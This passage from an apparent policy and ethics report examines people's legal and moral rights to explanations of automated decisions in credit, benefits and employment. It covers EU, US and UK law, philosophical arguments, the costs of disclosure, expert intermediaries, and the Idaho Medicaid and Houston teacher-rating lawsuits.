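BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the federation of European consumer organisations, also points out that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Someone rejected by a model without human involvement would normally use the GDPR instead. Article 86 matters more for someone like a job applicant whose file a recruiter reads alongside a model's score. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone those for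 uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may be of little use before then.

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. When a bank refuses credit, it has to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The bank can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. If it used a score from a credit agency, it also has to tell her that score and the main factors behind it.

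The fictional applicant's US notice might therefore list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of residence", two phrases from the official sample form. She would learn that her move counted against her, which an EU bank giving a counterfactual could leave out. But she would not learn that an income of 52,500 would have been enough, because US law does not require the bank to tell her. She would usually receive the US notice without asking, but would have to request information under Article 15 of the GDPR.

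California's new rules are closer to the European approach. On request, a business must explain the logic of its system well enough for the person to understand how it processed her data to produce its output. The explanation may include technical detail, such as the parameters behind the output, but the business can leave out trade secrets. In CK's case, by contrast, the company would have to submit the alleged secret to an authority or a court. The California rules may be of little help with bank loans, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law covers.

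Colorado's law mainly requires organisations to tell people what part the technology played, and lets people correct their data and ask for a human review. That would be enough for Aisha, who could show that the bank had the wrong figure, but it may not tell someone like Behm why an employer treats his test answers as a sign of poor performance.

The UK has made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. Rijo explains that they may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People still have a right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision, and the wording of that right is much the same as in the EU. UK courts may take CK's case into account but don't have to follow it, so a UK court could decide that a more general explanation is enough.

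### Explanations that reveal infringements

In its January 2026 paper, BEUC asks the EU to issue guidelines requiring explanations under the AI Act to enable consumers to identify possible infringements of the law, as well as give the reasons for a decision. BEUC says a consumer should be able to tell whether the organisation told her it was using a high-risk system, whether a person effectively supervised the system, and whether the company met its duties on data quality, testing and risk.

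BEUC bases this on the reasoning in CK's case. The CJEU determined what an explanation must contain from its purpose, which was to let the person contest an automated decision. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority, so BEUC argues that an explanation under the Act must contain what they need to make a complaint. BEUC also cites an earlier CJEU case about an unexplained decision, in which the court held that people need enough information to judge whether going to court is worthwhile.

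This would go well beyond a counterfactual. The fictional applicant can't tell from the figure of 52,500 whether the bank tested its model properly or trained it on biased data. To find out, she would need some information about the past loans in the training data and the model's errors, which is part of a technical explanation. BEUC does not ask for the formula, though. The bank could tell her in a few sentences when it last tested the model, how often the model had been wrong, and whether a staff member had reviewed her case.

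The wording of Article 86 gives BEUC only limited support. An explanation of the system's role would probably have to mention whether a person reviewed the decision, but "the main elements of the decision" doesn't naturally cover the quality of the training data. People also may not need that much information to complain. Under the Act they need grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules, not proof, and the authority can then obtain the technical documentation itself. Most applicants couldn't tell from a summary of test results whether the testing was good enough.

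BEUC's argument is stronger for infringements that the person can recognise herself. If the bank writes that a loan officer reviewed her application, but the refusal arrived two seconds after she submitted it, she can see grounds for a complaint without knowing any statistics. She can also see them if the list of data includes something the bank had no right to use.

The paper also argues that, however much technical detail people get, organisations should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If they believe they don't owe an explanation, they should say why within a short, fixed time. A consumer who suspects an infringement after reading the explanation could then take the matter to the authority. A deadline like this would have helped CK, who was still in court more than five years after winning the right to an answer.

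## What decision subjects are owed, and what disclosure costs

CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet because EU law gave her a right to one. Philosophers disagree about whether companies would owe people explanations without such a law, and what those explanations would have to contain. Two of the best-known defenders of explanations, Vredenburgh and Lazar, ask for less technical detail than one might expect. Several critics think other measures would protect people better.

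### Explanations for people who have to speak for themselves

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. and never tell him why. He can't prove his innocence without knowing the charge, and he couldn't have avoided arrest without knowing the rules. Vredenburgh opens *The Right to Explanation* with his story and compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after the city introduced a model in 2009 to rate them. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals.

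Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules, plan how to meet them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She thinks people need this ability most in institutions where some have power over others and nobody can realistically opt out. These institutions include private companies that control things people can hardly do without.

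An important interest doesn't automatically create a right, because rights impose burdens on others. Vredenburgh therefore sets three conditions: the interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat; explanations must protect it better than the alternatives would; and the burden must be small enough that nobody could reasonably reject it.

She then works out what an explanation must contain from what people need it for. To criticise a rule or its use, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know which behaviour generally leads to the result the rule rewards. The fictional bank would have to tell its applicant that it gives recent movers lower scores and why it treats a move as a sign of risk. It would also have to tell her what generally helps people repay their loans. A counterfactual explanation doesn't cover this, because it describes only what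 would have changed the score.

None of this requires disclosing the formula. Vredenburgh asks for a high-level description of how the model's inputs relate to its outputs, not for its code or a record of how it processed one person's data. This description is a technical explanation because it covers the whole model, but the bank could give it in a few sentences. Someone like Aisha, whose bank had a wrong figure on record, would still need to see her file.

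How much an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about depends on the stakes. If a decision can impose a serious harm or take away an entitlement, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to meet the rules. For benefits such as a job, she accepts a more abstract explanation as long as all competitors are equally able to understand it. She also thinks personal explanations matter less where banks have to use several scoring models, presumably because someone who fails under one might pass under another.

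### Duties of consideration

Other philosophers think that self-advocacy can't support the right on its own. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2025) argue that decision makers owe people proper consideration, which involves several duties. Some concern evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using evidence that is morally off limits. Others concern how the decision maker weighs the person's interests and choices. Automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and the three philosophers consider this a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

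This changes who needs to understand the model. Even if an applicant never asked why a bank refused her, the bank could have failed to consider her properly, for instance by ignoring a fact in her file that showed she could repay. To avoid this, the bank's staff would have to know what the model takes into account. The applicant might need much less, such as a credible assurance that the staff had checked.

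According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw (2025) looks for a deeper basis than self-advocacy. Dishaw wants a justification to give the reasons for the particular decision, which a general account of the bank's rules would not do. Those reasons are easier to give with a model that people can read than with a complex one, so Dishaw's demand may be a stronger argument for simple models than for sending people technical documents.

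### Explanations for the whole community

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. He is concerned with organisations that use computer systems to govern people, that is, to set and enforce an institution's rules. To govern legitimately, an organisation must have limits on what it may do and be held to account. It also needs authority from the people it governs. Lazar argues that it can have neither legitimacy nor authority unless a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether it meets these conditions.

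Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies only those residents and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did appoint this person, but neither you nor anyone else can confirm it, so he doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

On this view, an explanation can matter even when the decision was right. Someone who clearly didn't qualify for a benefit may have no complaint about losing it, but other citizens can still object if the agency used a power they never gave it. Lazar requires only that the organisation be able to explain a decision if people ask, and often an account of the whole system is enough.

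He says this does not require detailed explanations of how complex models operate. But he wants to know which rules the system applies, what data the developers trained it on, and who is responsible for it. He also wants to know whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether the engineers chose arbitrarily between equally good models that treat some people very differently. Much of this belongs in a technical explanation, though he mainly leaves out the computation inside the model.

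Similarly, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect in legitimacy but says that people need access to reasons "or credible substitutes for them", not a mechanical account of every output.

Lazar's argument applies most clearly to public agencies such as the French family benefits agency, whose scoring model affects households that can't go elsewhere. It is less clear that one bank among many governs its applicants. A credit agency whose scores most lenders use has something closer to the kind of power he describes. Even then, his argument mainly supports publishing facts about the system. Vredenburgh's argument gives a stronger claim to an individual who wants to know why she was refused.

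### Doubts about the right

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that an explanation should identify something that made a difference to the decision, but that this often isn't enough to do what supporters of explanations want. In Taylor's example, a mortgage applicant learns that the bank refused her because she has no long loan history. The bank might use loan history because it shows how responsibly people borrow, or only because it is correlated with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair, so she also needs to know why the bank uses loan history.

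Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanation. First, with complex models, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference to a decision. Second, a model has no motives, so asking for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. Third, organisations that had to provide all this information would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever have, so the case for the right would have to be strong enough to justify overhauling whole industries.

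The first problem affects rankings of reasons more than counterfactuals, which the bank can test by rerunning the model. The second has a fairly simple answer, because people at the bank chose the data, the target and the threshold, and can give their reasons. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation would exist partly to end that secrecy. If the bank doesn't know why loan history predicts repayment, it can say so, and that is useful for the applicant to know.

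Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that officials who use AI systems also need reasons from them, because an official can be responsible for a decision based on a system's recommendation only if an explanation of the recommendation is available. This supports giving reasons to the loan officer, whether or not the applicant sees them.

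Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it on that basis without working out why it does so. This is a good way to find unfair patterns, but Taylor admits that it is unclear how well it would protect individual autonomy, and the fictional applicant couldn't learn from approval rates what to change. The proposal would also still require technical information, because developers test a model partly by looking at its results across many people.

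Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a single bureaucratic decision, a right to an account of a whole automated system, and a right based on the idea that public rules need reasons everyone can accept. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for other policies in similar areas.

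The law already requires some of what an explanation would provide, so part of a right to explanation may well be unnecessary. But Vredenburgh points out that the protections depend on one another, because people who are refused benefits need an explanation to know whether to appeal and an appeals process to get the refusal overturned.

People can use an explanation to defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it independently. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where nobody can fix the criteria in advance and the decision maker has to discover them. They find the same conflict in human decisions. They argue that organisations would make worse decisions if they had to give thorough explanations everywhere, so people's need to defend their interests can't support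 a general right to explanation.

An experienced director hiring someone to lead a new research group may recognise a promising candidate without being able to state a rule that someone else could apply. If the director had to justify every choice by criteria that a rejected candidate could check, such as the number of publications, the group might end up with the most published candidate instead of the best one.

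The argument is weaker for an ordinary loan. The bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, and it can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that people can check. Cordasco and Véliz accept that thorough explanations may be justified on other grounds, including legality, fairness and trust. So even if they are right about self-advocacy, Behm could still have a claim to an explanation from the employers that used his personality test.

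*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) puts more weight on procedure. It argues against letting AI largely replace human decision-making and leaving people only to check the outputs. But it accepts opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as someone can still explain the decision. For example, a director might use a model to find candidates she would otherwise have overlooked, then choose among them for reasons she can state.

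### Whether we ask more of machines than of people

If a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant can expect reasons, but not an account of what happened in the officer's brain. So it may seem unfair to ask for more when the bank uses a model. Huang and Grote associate this worry about a double standard with Zerilli and colleagues (2019), among others, and note that a double standard could have undesirable effects on how people design institutions.

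Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives an example of a bad explanation for a job rejection: neuron 164 sent a signal to neuron 167, which eventually led the system to choose someone else. That could be true but useless to the candidate. A driver who says that the engine died because she forgot to press the clutch leaves out nearly all the physics, but she has explained what happened. Simplified reasons for a model's decision can also be true, as long as the missing details would not have changed what the person needed to do.

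But having to give reasons also influences the person making the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that a human decision maker who has to justify a decision worries about her reputation, her colleagues' approval and the chance that someone will review it. Where the law doesn't require reasons, it may restrain people in another way. Jurors, for example, don't have to explain a verdict but must discuss it with one another. If the bank replaces the loan officer with a model but still sends out reasons, the applicant loses the protection that came from the officer having to justify her decisions, so the bank has to provide some of it by other means, such as testing.

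Scale is another difference. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. No single judge has that much influence. Someone turned down by a prejudiced loan officer can go to another bank, but a flaw in a widely used model can affect her at every bank she tries.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022, according to Taylor, that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. Other philosophers avoid a double standard by asking more of everyone. The right Vredenburgh defends applies to any bureaucracy with opaque rules, whether or not it uses computers. Behrends and colleagues also address the double-standard objection. A duty to consider someone properly would bind a loan officer as much as a bank that uses a model.

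It is also practical to ask more of models than of people, because we can more easily check the reasons given for their decisions. A bank can remove the sentence that mentions an applicant's religion and run its model again, often at very little cost, but it can't make a loan officer forget the applicant's religion and decide again. People give false reasons too, sometimes without realising it, and we put up with this partly because we have no good way to check. Holding models to a stricter standard isn't unfair to them, because the standard exists to protect applicants and a stricter one protects them better.

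The analogy therefore works best for the letter to the applicant, which can give reasons at the level a good loan officer would. It doesn't work as an argument against testing the model or publishing the results. Even when people make the decisions, we don't always rely on their stated reasons. The US rule of thumb for suspicious hiring patterns compares the share of applicants hired from each group, whatever the employer's staff say about their motives.

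### A legal justification instead of a technical explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses the comparison with judges to argue that a decision needs a justification. We ask a judge to state the facts, apply the law and show how one leads to the other, not to tell us which of her neurons fired, what mood she was in or how her mind wandered during the case. Philosophers distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from how they can defend it, and Górski thinks the usual methods of explaining AI address only the first.

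He calls the result a "regulatory fiction". A bank can send a list of weights and formally meet its duty to explain, even though the applicant can't use them. In his view, even the source code, weights and training data wouldn't give her knowledge she could act on unless the bank also connected them to her case. *An Uninterpretable Right* makes a similar complaint about explanation rights in EU law, calling them reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are so different.

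A justification would contain the facts of the case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument that links them. Górski also cites official EU guidelines under which an organisation should explain which categories of data it used, why it considers them relevant, how it built a profile from them, and how it used that profile in the decision. The organisation can leave out the inner workings of the model.

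The formula shows that the fictional applicant's recent move lowered her score by 0.6 points, as much as a 15,000 drop in annual income would have. It doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to count the move. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the bank had to justify its decision, it would have to argue that a change of address meets this standard, and she could disagree without doing any calculations.

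The bank would also have to defend its threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that no prediction is certain, so an organisation has to choose how much risk of error to accept, which is ultimately an ethical decision. If the bank raises its threshold, it will lose less money on bad loans but refuse more people who would have repaid. The bank can't settle which of these matters more by describing the model in more detail.

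Muralidharan and Savulescu argue in *All you need is…. justification* (2026) that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, planning, contesting and trust better than transparency does. Kolářová and Schmude write in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026) that contesting a decision requires access to its rationale, not only to the system. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that people can contest a decision only if the organisation has recorded the rule, the data and its authority to decide.

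The weakness of this approach is that a good legal justification may have little to do with the actual decision. In one loan refusal, Arcuschin and colleagues found that a sentence about religion had made the difference, not the stated debt ratio. A lawyer could have written an excellent justification of that refusal that also missed the real reason.

Górski's comparison suggests a partial remedy. A Polish judge who relies on an expert may not simply report that the expert has decided the case, and a bank that buys a credit score should likewise do more than repeat it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities relied on opaque risk scores because the "computer said so", which contributed to discrimination against families. If a loan officer weighs the facts and could depart from the score, the reasons in the bank's letter can be its actual reasons. Otherwise, someone has to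 test whether the model's decision depends on those reasons.

Górski also goes too far in saying that numerical weights are of no use to the people affected. Some supporters of the Austrian employment model turned against it because they saw in its weights something specific that the agency would have to justify. A general statement that the agency had good reasons for its data would not have changed their minds.

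### Applicants who adapt to the rules

Vredenburgh argues that the drawbacks of disclosure are tolerable but doesn't measure them. Some would arise even if the bank disclosed information only to the applicant, while others would arise only if it told the public.

A common worry is that people who know the rules will improve their data without becoming any more likely to repay. The fictional applicant could get the loan with a debt ratio of 0.05. If her parents lend her the money to pay off her debts, and the bank doesn't record family loans, she can reach that ratio while owing as much as before. An applicant whose parents have no savings can't do this. SCHUFA's published table creates a milder temptation, since someone might take out a credit card years before applying for a loan just to get the points for an old card.

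Other borrowers may pay for this. Suppose 5% of settled borrowers default and 15% of recent movers do. The bank lends to 900 settled people and expects 45 defaults. Then 100 recent movers learn to keep their old addresses on file, and the bank approves them too. It now expects 60 defaults among 1,000 borrowers who all look settled, so its default rate rises from 5% to 6%. It might raise interest rates for all of them, or stop using addresses and look for something harder to fake.

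But many people who adapt to the rules do what the bank wants. If the applicant pays off her debts, she becomes better able to repay a new loan. Vredenburgh would encourage this by telling people what causes good outcomes instead of which proxies the organisation measures. Her example of adapting to a proxy is a university that builds recreational facilities to climb a ranking, which may do nothing for its students' welfare. This is only a partial solution, because banks often use proxies when they can't measure the cause.

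Keeping the rules secret also benefits some people, because those with a relative in banking or the money for an adviser can often find out roughly what counts. Vredenburgh argues that fair competition requires people to be equally able to meet the rules. Publishing the rules helps people without such contacts or money, but it doesn't help those who know what to do and can't afford to do it.

The risk of strategic behaviour is a poor reason to give the applicant a letter but withhold the formula. She can already learn what to change from a letter that names her recent move or a debt ratio of 0.05. Publishing the formula adds to the risk mainly because people can prepare before they first apply and one adviser can use it for thousands of clients.

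If an insurer tells a customer that it never checks claims below 500 euros for fraud, he can split a large false claim into several small ones and tell others how to do it. This risk is a reason to withhold at least the exact rule from the customer as well as the public. The insurer could still tell him what evidence it found in his case and let him reply to it. The danger seems smaller for the French benefits model, because a household can't easily invent or remove a student son to avoid a check.

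### Trade secrets, copied models and other people's data

A company may have spent years collecting the loan records behind its formula. If it publishes the formula, a competitor can use it for free, and companies may invest less in better models. This is mainly an argument against public disclosure. An applicant who learns her own values for each factor threatens the business only if she and many others share theirs. In the EU, an authority or court can decide how much of an alleged secret she may see.

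Górski reports that European courts have generally let companies describe the data, the main factors and the role of automation while keeping the source code and exact parameters secret. This protects most of what a competitor would want, and he says the applicant loses little because she needs a justification more than the code. Secrecy harms her more when the company also uses it to avoid naming the factors or explaining why they are relevant.

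Even plain reasons can reveal a model if someone collects enough of them. Three exact counterfactuals were enough to work out the fictional bank's approval rule. For a weighted sum of 20 features, a competitor would need about 20 exact statements that each provide new information, which it could get by buying applicants' letters. Rounding makes this harder. If the bank writes "about 53,000" instead of 52,500, the letter is almost as useful to the applicant, but the competitor gets only an approximate equation. The bank can also limit how many alternative inputs each person may try.

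These precautions are less useful against applicants who pool their letters, though pooling can also serve good purposes, such as finding discrimination. A bank that publishes its formula no longer has to worry about someone copying it from the letters. SCHUFA has published the formula for its new score, and the French agency has released its source code. Both organisations evidently consider the risk acceptable, but neither is in the position of a small lender whose main advantage is its model.

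Other people's privacy is a separate concern, because a company can't waive it. A formula with three weights reveals almost nothing about any past borrower, but training records or a comparison with a small group may reveal a great deal. If the bank tells the applicant that five approved borrowers in her street earn 50,000 on average, and she knows that four of them earn 190,000 in total, she can work out that the fifth earns 60,000. The bank can avoid this by using larger groups and by inventing a typical applicant instead of describing a real one.

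This concern is a reason not to give the applicant other people's records, and a stronger reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding her own. A full explanation of why she was refused would reveal her income, her debts and perhaps her health, so her privacy is a reason to give it to her and not to the public.

### Expense and too much information

Vredenburgh infers from existing law that companies can afford to give explanations. Under UK guidance on discipline at work, employers are already expected to have clear rules and record their reasons, and US lenders give reasons for refusing credit. This is good evidence that companies can afford to give plain reasons, but weaker evidence that they can afford to give a detailed technical explanation of every decision, which no such law requires.

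She thinks fully personal explanations would cost too much, because an organisation would have to collect extensive data about each person, document every detail and pay staff to explain it. Language models have since made it cheap to write a personal letter, but checking that the letter is true still takes work.

She proposes combining general rules with free experts instead. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people a week and 2% of them want an hour with an adviser. That takes 20 hours a week, about half of a full-time job. If half of them want an hour, the bank needs more than 12 full-time advisers. The cost depends heavily on how many people ask, and better letters might reduce that number.

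For technical documents, the bank has to describe its training data and test results only once for each version of the model, however many people it refuses. EU rules will require much of this documentation for high-risk systems anyway. Once it exists, publishing it costs little, though there are risks to secrecy and privacy. Producing a new technical account for each applicant costs much more, especially if experts have to trace the computation inside a large neural network.

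Finally, a technical explanation can burden the person who reads it. Górski describes research in which people didn't know how to interpret the output of standard explanation tools. They needed instructions to get started, and he warns that instructions can also introduce bias. Someone who has just lost a benefit may have little patience for a document she can't follow, and may give up on a complaint she could have won.

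This is an argument only against sending everyone the full bundle. The bank could still make it available by putting the main reasons, the data it used and the name of someone to call on the first page, with a link to the formula for anyone who wants it. An applicant who never opens the link is no worse off, and she can still forward it to someone who can understand the formula.

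## Giving the technical explanation to experts instead

Someone who can't follow the bank's formula can pass it to an expert. Many researchers and regulators would normally give the person plain reasons for the decision and give the technical material to an expert who uses it on her behalf. Their proposals differ in how much the expert sees and what the person hears back.

| Arrangement | Who asks | What the expert gets | What the person gets back | Who pays | Status |
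|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered explanation | The person, if she wants more than the first page | The deeper layers | The main reasons, with more on request | The deciding organisation | In UK guidance |
| Model card | Nobody has to | A short summary of the model's tests and design choices | The same summary | The developer | In use, usually without the most important features |
| Case worker with queries | The person, with the case worker's help | A limited number of runs of the model | Answers to her own what-if questions | Undecided | Proposed |
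| Intermediary | The person or a supervisor | The model, its training data and its documentation | A plain report on her decision | Taxpayers or the companies | Proposed |
| Approval before use | The developer | Evidence that the model is safe | An assurance | Undecided | Proposed |
| Expert in a lawsuit | A party or the judge | Whatever the judge makes the other side disclose | A ruling or a settlement | Usually the parties | In use |

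### Layers and model cards

ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the UK data protection regulator and the national AI institute, says an organisation should explain both what happened in one case (an outcome-based explanation) and how it makes such decisions in general (a process-based explanation). The fictional bank would explain the outcome by telling the applicant that her recent move lowered her score, and the process by telling her how it tests the model and who is responsible for it. The bank could do both in plain words, so this distinction differs from the one between lay and technical explanations.

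The draft recommends putting the most relevant information in a first layer and the rest in a second. In most cases, the reasons for the decision and the people responsible for it should have priority. But the regulator and the institute expect some people to want the rest too, and they want organisations to make it available. Under this approach, an expert can help the applicant with the second layer, but the applicant still has access to it.

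A staff member who makes the final decision also translates the model's statistical result into everyday reasons, after training in what such models can't do. The guidance is not binding, and the bank writes every layer of the explanation itself.

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its performance and the value judgements its developers made. Huang and Grote suggest that it also list the features that matter most on average. This would give an applicant, or someone advising her, an idea of what to ask about, though it wouldn't tell her why the bank refused her.

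### Case workers and a limited number of questions

Huang and Grote propose case workers who would help people put their own what-if questions to the model. This would require only the model's answers, not its formula. Because the applicant would choose the questions, the bank couldn't give her only the counterfactuals that suit it.

The number of questions has to be limited, so it matters which ones the fictional applicant asks. Suppose she finds that her file lists her debt ratio as 0.5 instead of 0.35 and wrongly says she moved in the past year. If she asks about correcting only the debt ratio, the score is −0.6, a refusal. If she asks about correcting only the move, the score is −0.3, also a refusal. She could easily conclude that neither mistake mattered, but correcting both brings her score to exactly 0, which is enough to get the loan.

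A case worker who had seen similar files would probably suggest testing the two together. Huang and Grote mention that someone with a limited number of questions could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the questions across different areas, such as demographic details, behaviour and finances.

Case workers already help people deal with public assistance programmes, but having them question models is only a proposal by Huang and Grote, who leave open how much expense is tolerable. It would also matter who employs the case workers, because one employed by the bank might hesitate to suggest questions likely to embarrass it.

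### A body between applicants and scoring companies

Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, propose that credit-scoring companies give their trained model, training data and documentation to an independent intermediary, in confidence. A refused applicant could then ask the intermediary for a report on her case. The report might combine SHAP values with a counterfactual, for example that another $1,000 in savings would probably have led to approval. The intermediary would also have to warn her that the report is a second-hand account of the model, and tell her how likely a change in her behaviour is to change her score.

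Supervisors would get a different report that describes how the model behaves overall, which features influence it most and how well it performs for different groups. Neither report would contain the source code.

The main advantage is that an intermediary with no stake in the refusal would choose the comparison group and the counterfactuals. The intermediary could also use the same method for every lender, so it would be harder for a lender to pick the one that makes its decisions look best.

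Experts would also take over a task that courts are poorly equipped to do. Since CK's case, authorities and judges have had to decide how much of an alleged trade secret a person may see, but Bauer and colleagues think these decision-makers often lack the technical knowledge to judge what the person needs. If someone enforces the right in a German civil court, the judge can order the parties to keep a secret from outsiders, but can't examine it without the opposing party seeing it too. The company therefore risks revealing too much, and the customer still can't be sure she has received enough.

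If the intermediary were a public agency, it could have the legal power to demand information, but it might be slow and short of specialists. If it were a business paid by the scoring companies, it would have a reason to please them. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, therefore want regulators to accredit intermediaries before they start work. They prefer this to lawsuits because courts have no stable technical standard for a good explanation. Under their proposal, an intermediary could not both help a company design its model and certify its explanations. Regulators would look more closely at an intermediary that earned most of its fees from a few large clients.

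A private intermediary would not release the bank from its own duty to explain, so the applicant could get two accounts of the same refusal. If they differed, she could use the difference to claim damages. She would then be in a better position than CK, who had no independent account to compare with the company's.

But data protection law complicates using a private firm as the intermediary. A firm that only processes data on the bank's instructions can't be an independent examiner, and one that shares responsibility with the bank takes on many more legal duties. The intermediary would also attract hackers, because it would hold many companies' models and often the personal data behind them. Nobody has set one up, and Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with pilot programmes.

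A simpler version already exists, in which the expert is a public authority. SCHUFA reportedly gave consumers simplified explanations in an app and disclosed full details only to data protection authorities.

### What experts found in Idaho

In the United States, people affected by secret models have obtained access for experts by going to court. The most informative case comes from Idaho, where Medicaid, the public health programme, gives adults with developmental and intellectual disabilities a yearly budget for care. An assessor interviews each person and enters the answers in a spreadsheet, which calculates the budget.

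Around 2011 the state introduced a new formula, and many budgets fell sharply, by as much as 42%, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute. When people asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it said the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, sued in 2012 on behalf of about 4,000 people.

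Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, interviewed the group's legal director, Richard Eppink, about what followed. Within a couple of weeks, the judge told the state to disclose the formula. The group then hired experts to examine the formula and the data behind it. They learned that the state had built the formula on only a third of its past records, after throwing out the rest because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. The formula also had fundamental statistical flaws, and the state's own tests had shown differences between regions that nobody could explain.

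Eppink asked officials under oath how the answers in an assessment became a dollar amount. Each said a colleague would know, and the colleague named someone else. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results for so many people that it violated the constitution.

Suppose the state had sent a man a plain letter correctly saying that his budget fell because his answers suggested he needed less help with cooking. He could have disputed those answers, but he couldn't have learned from the letter that the state had discarded most of its data. However, the people in this case received no explanation at all, so the case doesn't show how much experts add for someone who already has good plain reasons and a copy of her file.

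Eppink put the cost of testing the system at about $50,000. One judge gave the example of a cut of $20,000 a year, and a person acting alone would have had to spend two and a half times that yearly loss on experts. Divided among 4,000 people, the cost was $12.50 each. People can therefore more easily afford expert examination when a mistake affects everyone than when it is in one person's file, where the cost can be prohibitive.

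Finding the flaws was also much quicker than replacing the formula. According to ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, the court ordered the state to test its automated systems, identify its standards, and plan for every participant to have someone to help them. That help is close to what Huang and Grote want from case workers, though without the queries. The state agreed to finish a new system by 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* reports that the state still had no new system in 2024. The court has since appointed a Special Master, who helps the two sides find a fair tool that participants can understand and reports to the judge.

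Secrecy became an issue again when the state wanted to use an assessment tool with a proprietary manual. In 2023 a federal judge ruled against keeping the manual from participants. According to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), the state could instead choose a tool whose owner didn't withhold such information.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

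Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, a private company. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

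Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but they couldn't recalculate their scores. Their union's expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, couldn't do it either. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, reports that SAS accused the teachers' side of breaking the order protecting its trade secrets, and that the court overruled the complaint.

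This is difficult partly because each teacher's score depends on the other teachers' results. Suppose there are only three teachers, and their students improved by 4, 5 and 9 points. The average is 6, so the first teacher is 2 points behind. If the 9 was a typing error for 6, the true average is 5 and the first teacher is only 1 point behind. With a standard error of 1, correcting the third teacher's record moves the first teacher from "below" to "no detectable difference".

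To check her own score, a teacher would need the test results of other teachers' students. Neither plain reasons nor the formula would give her those, and the students' families could reasonably object if she got them. An expert bound to secrecy could examine the results without passing them on. Privacy is a stronger argument for expert access than the difficulty of the mathematics, because it applies even to a teacher who is a trained statistician.

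The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods wasn't enough, and that the controllers should have had the chance to arrange their own test. They needed a sample to give to an expert, since nobody expected them to understand the chemistry themselves.

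The expert in Houston showed that the scores were impossible to check, without showing that any particular score was wrong. That was enough for the court to let the teachers' due process claim go ahead. It rejected their other claims, including that the ratings were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. The district then settled and agreed not to use the scores, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*.

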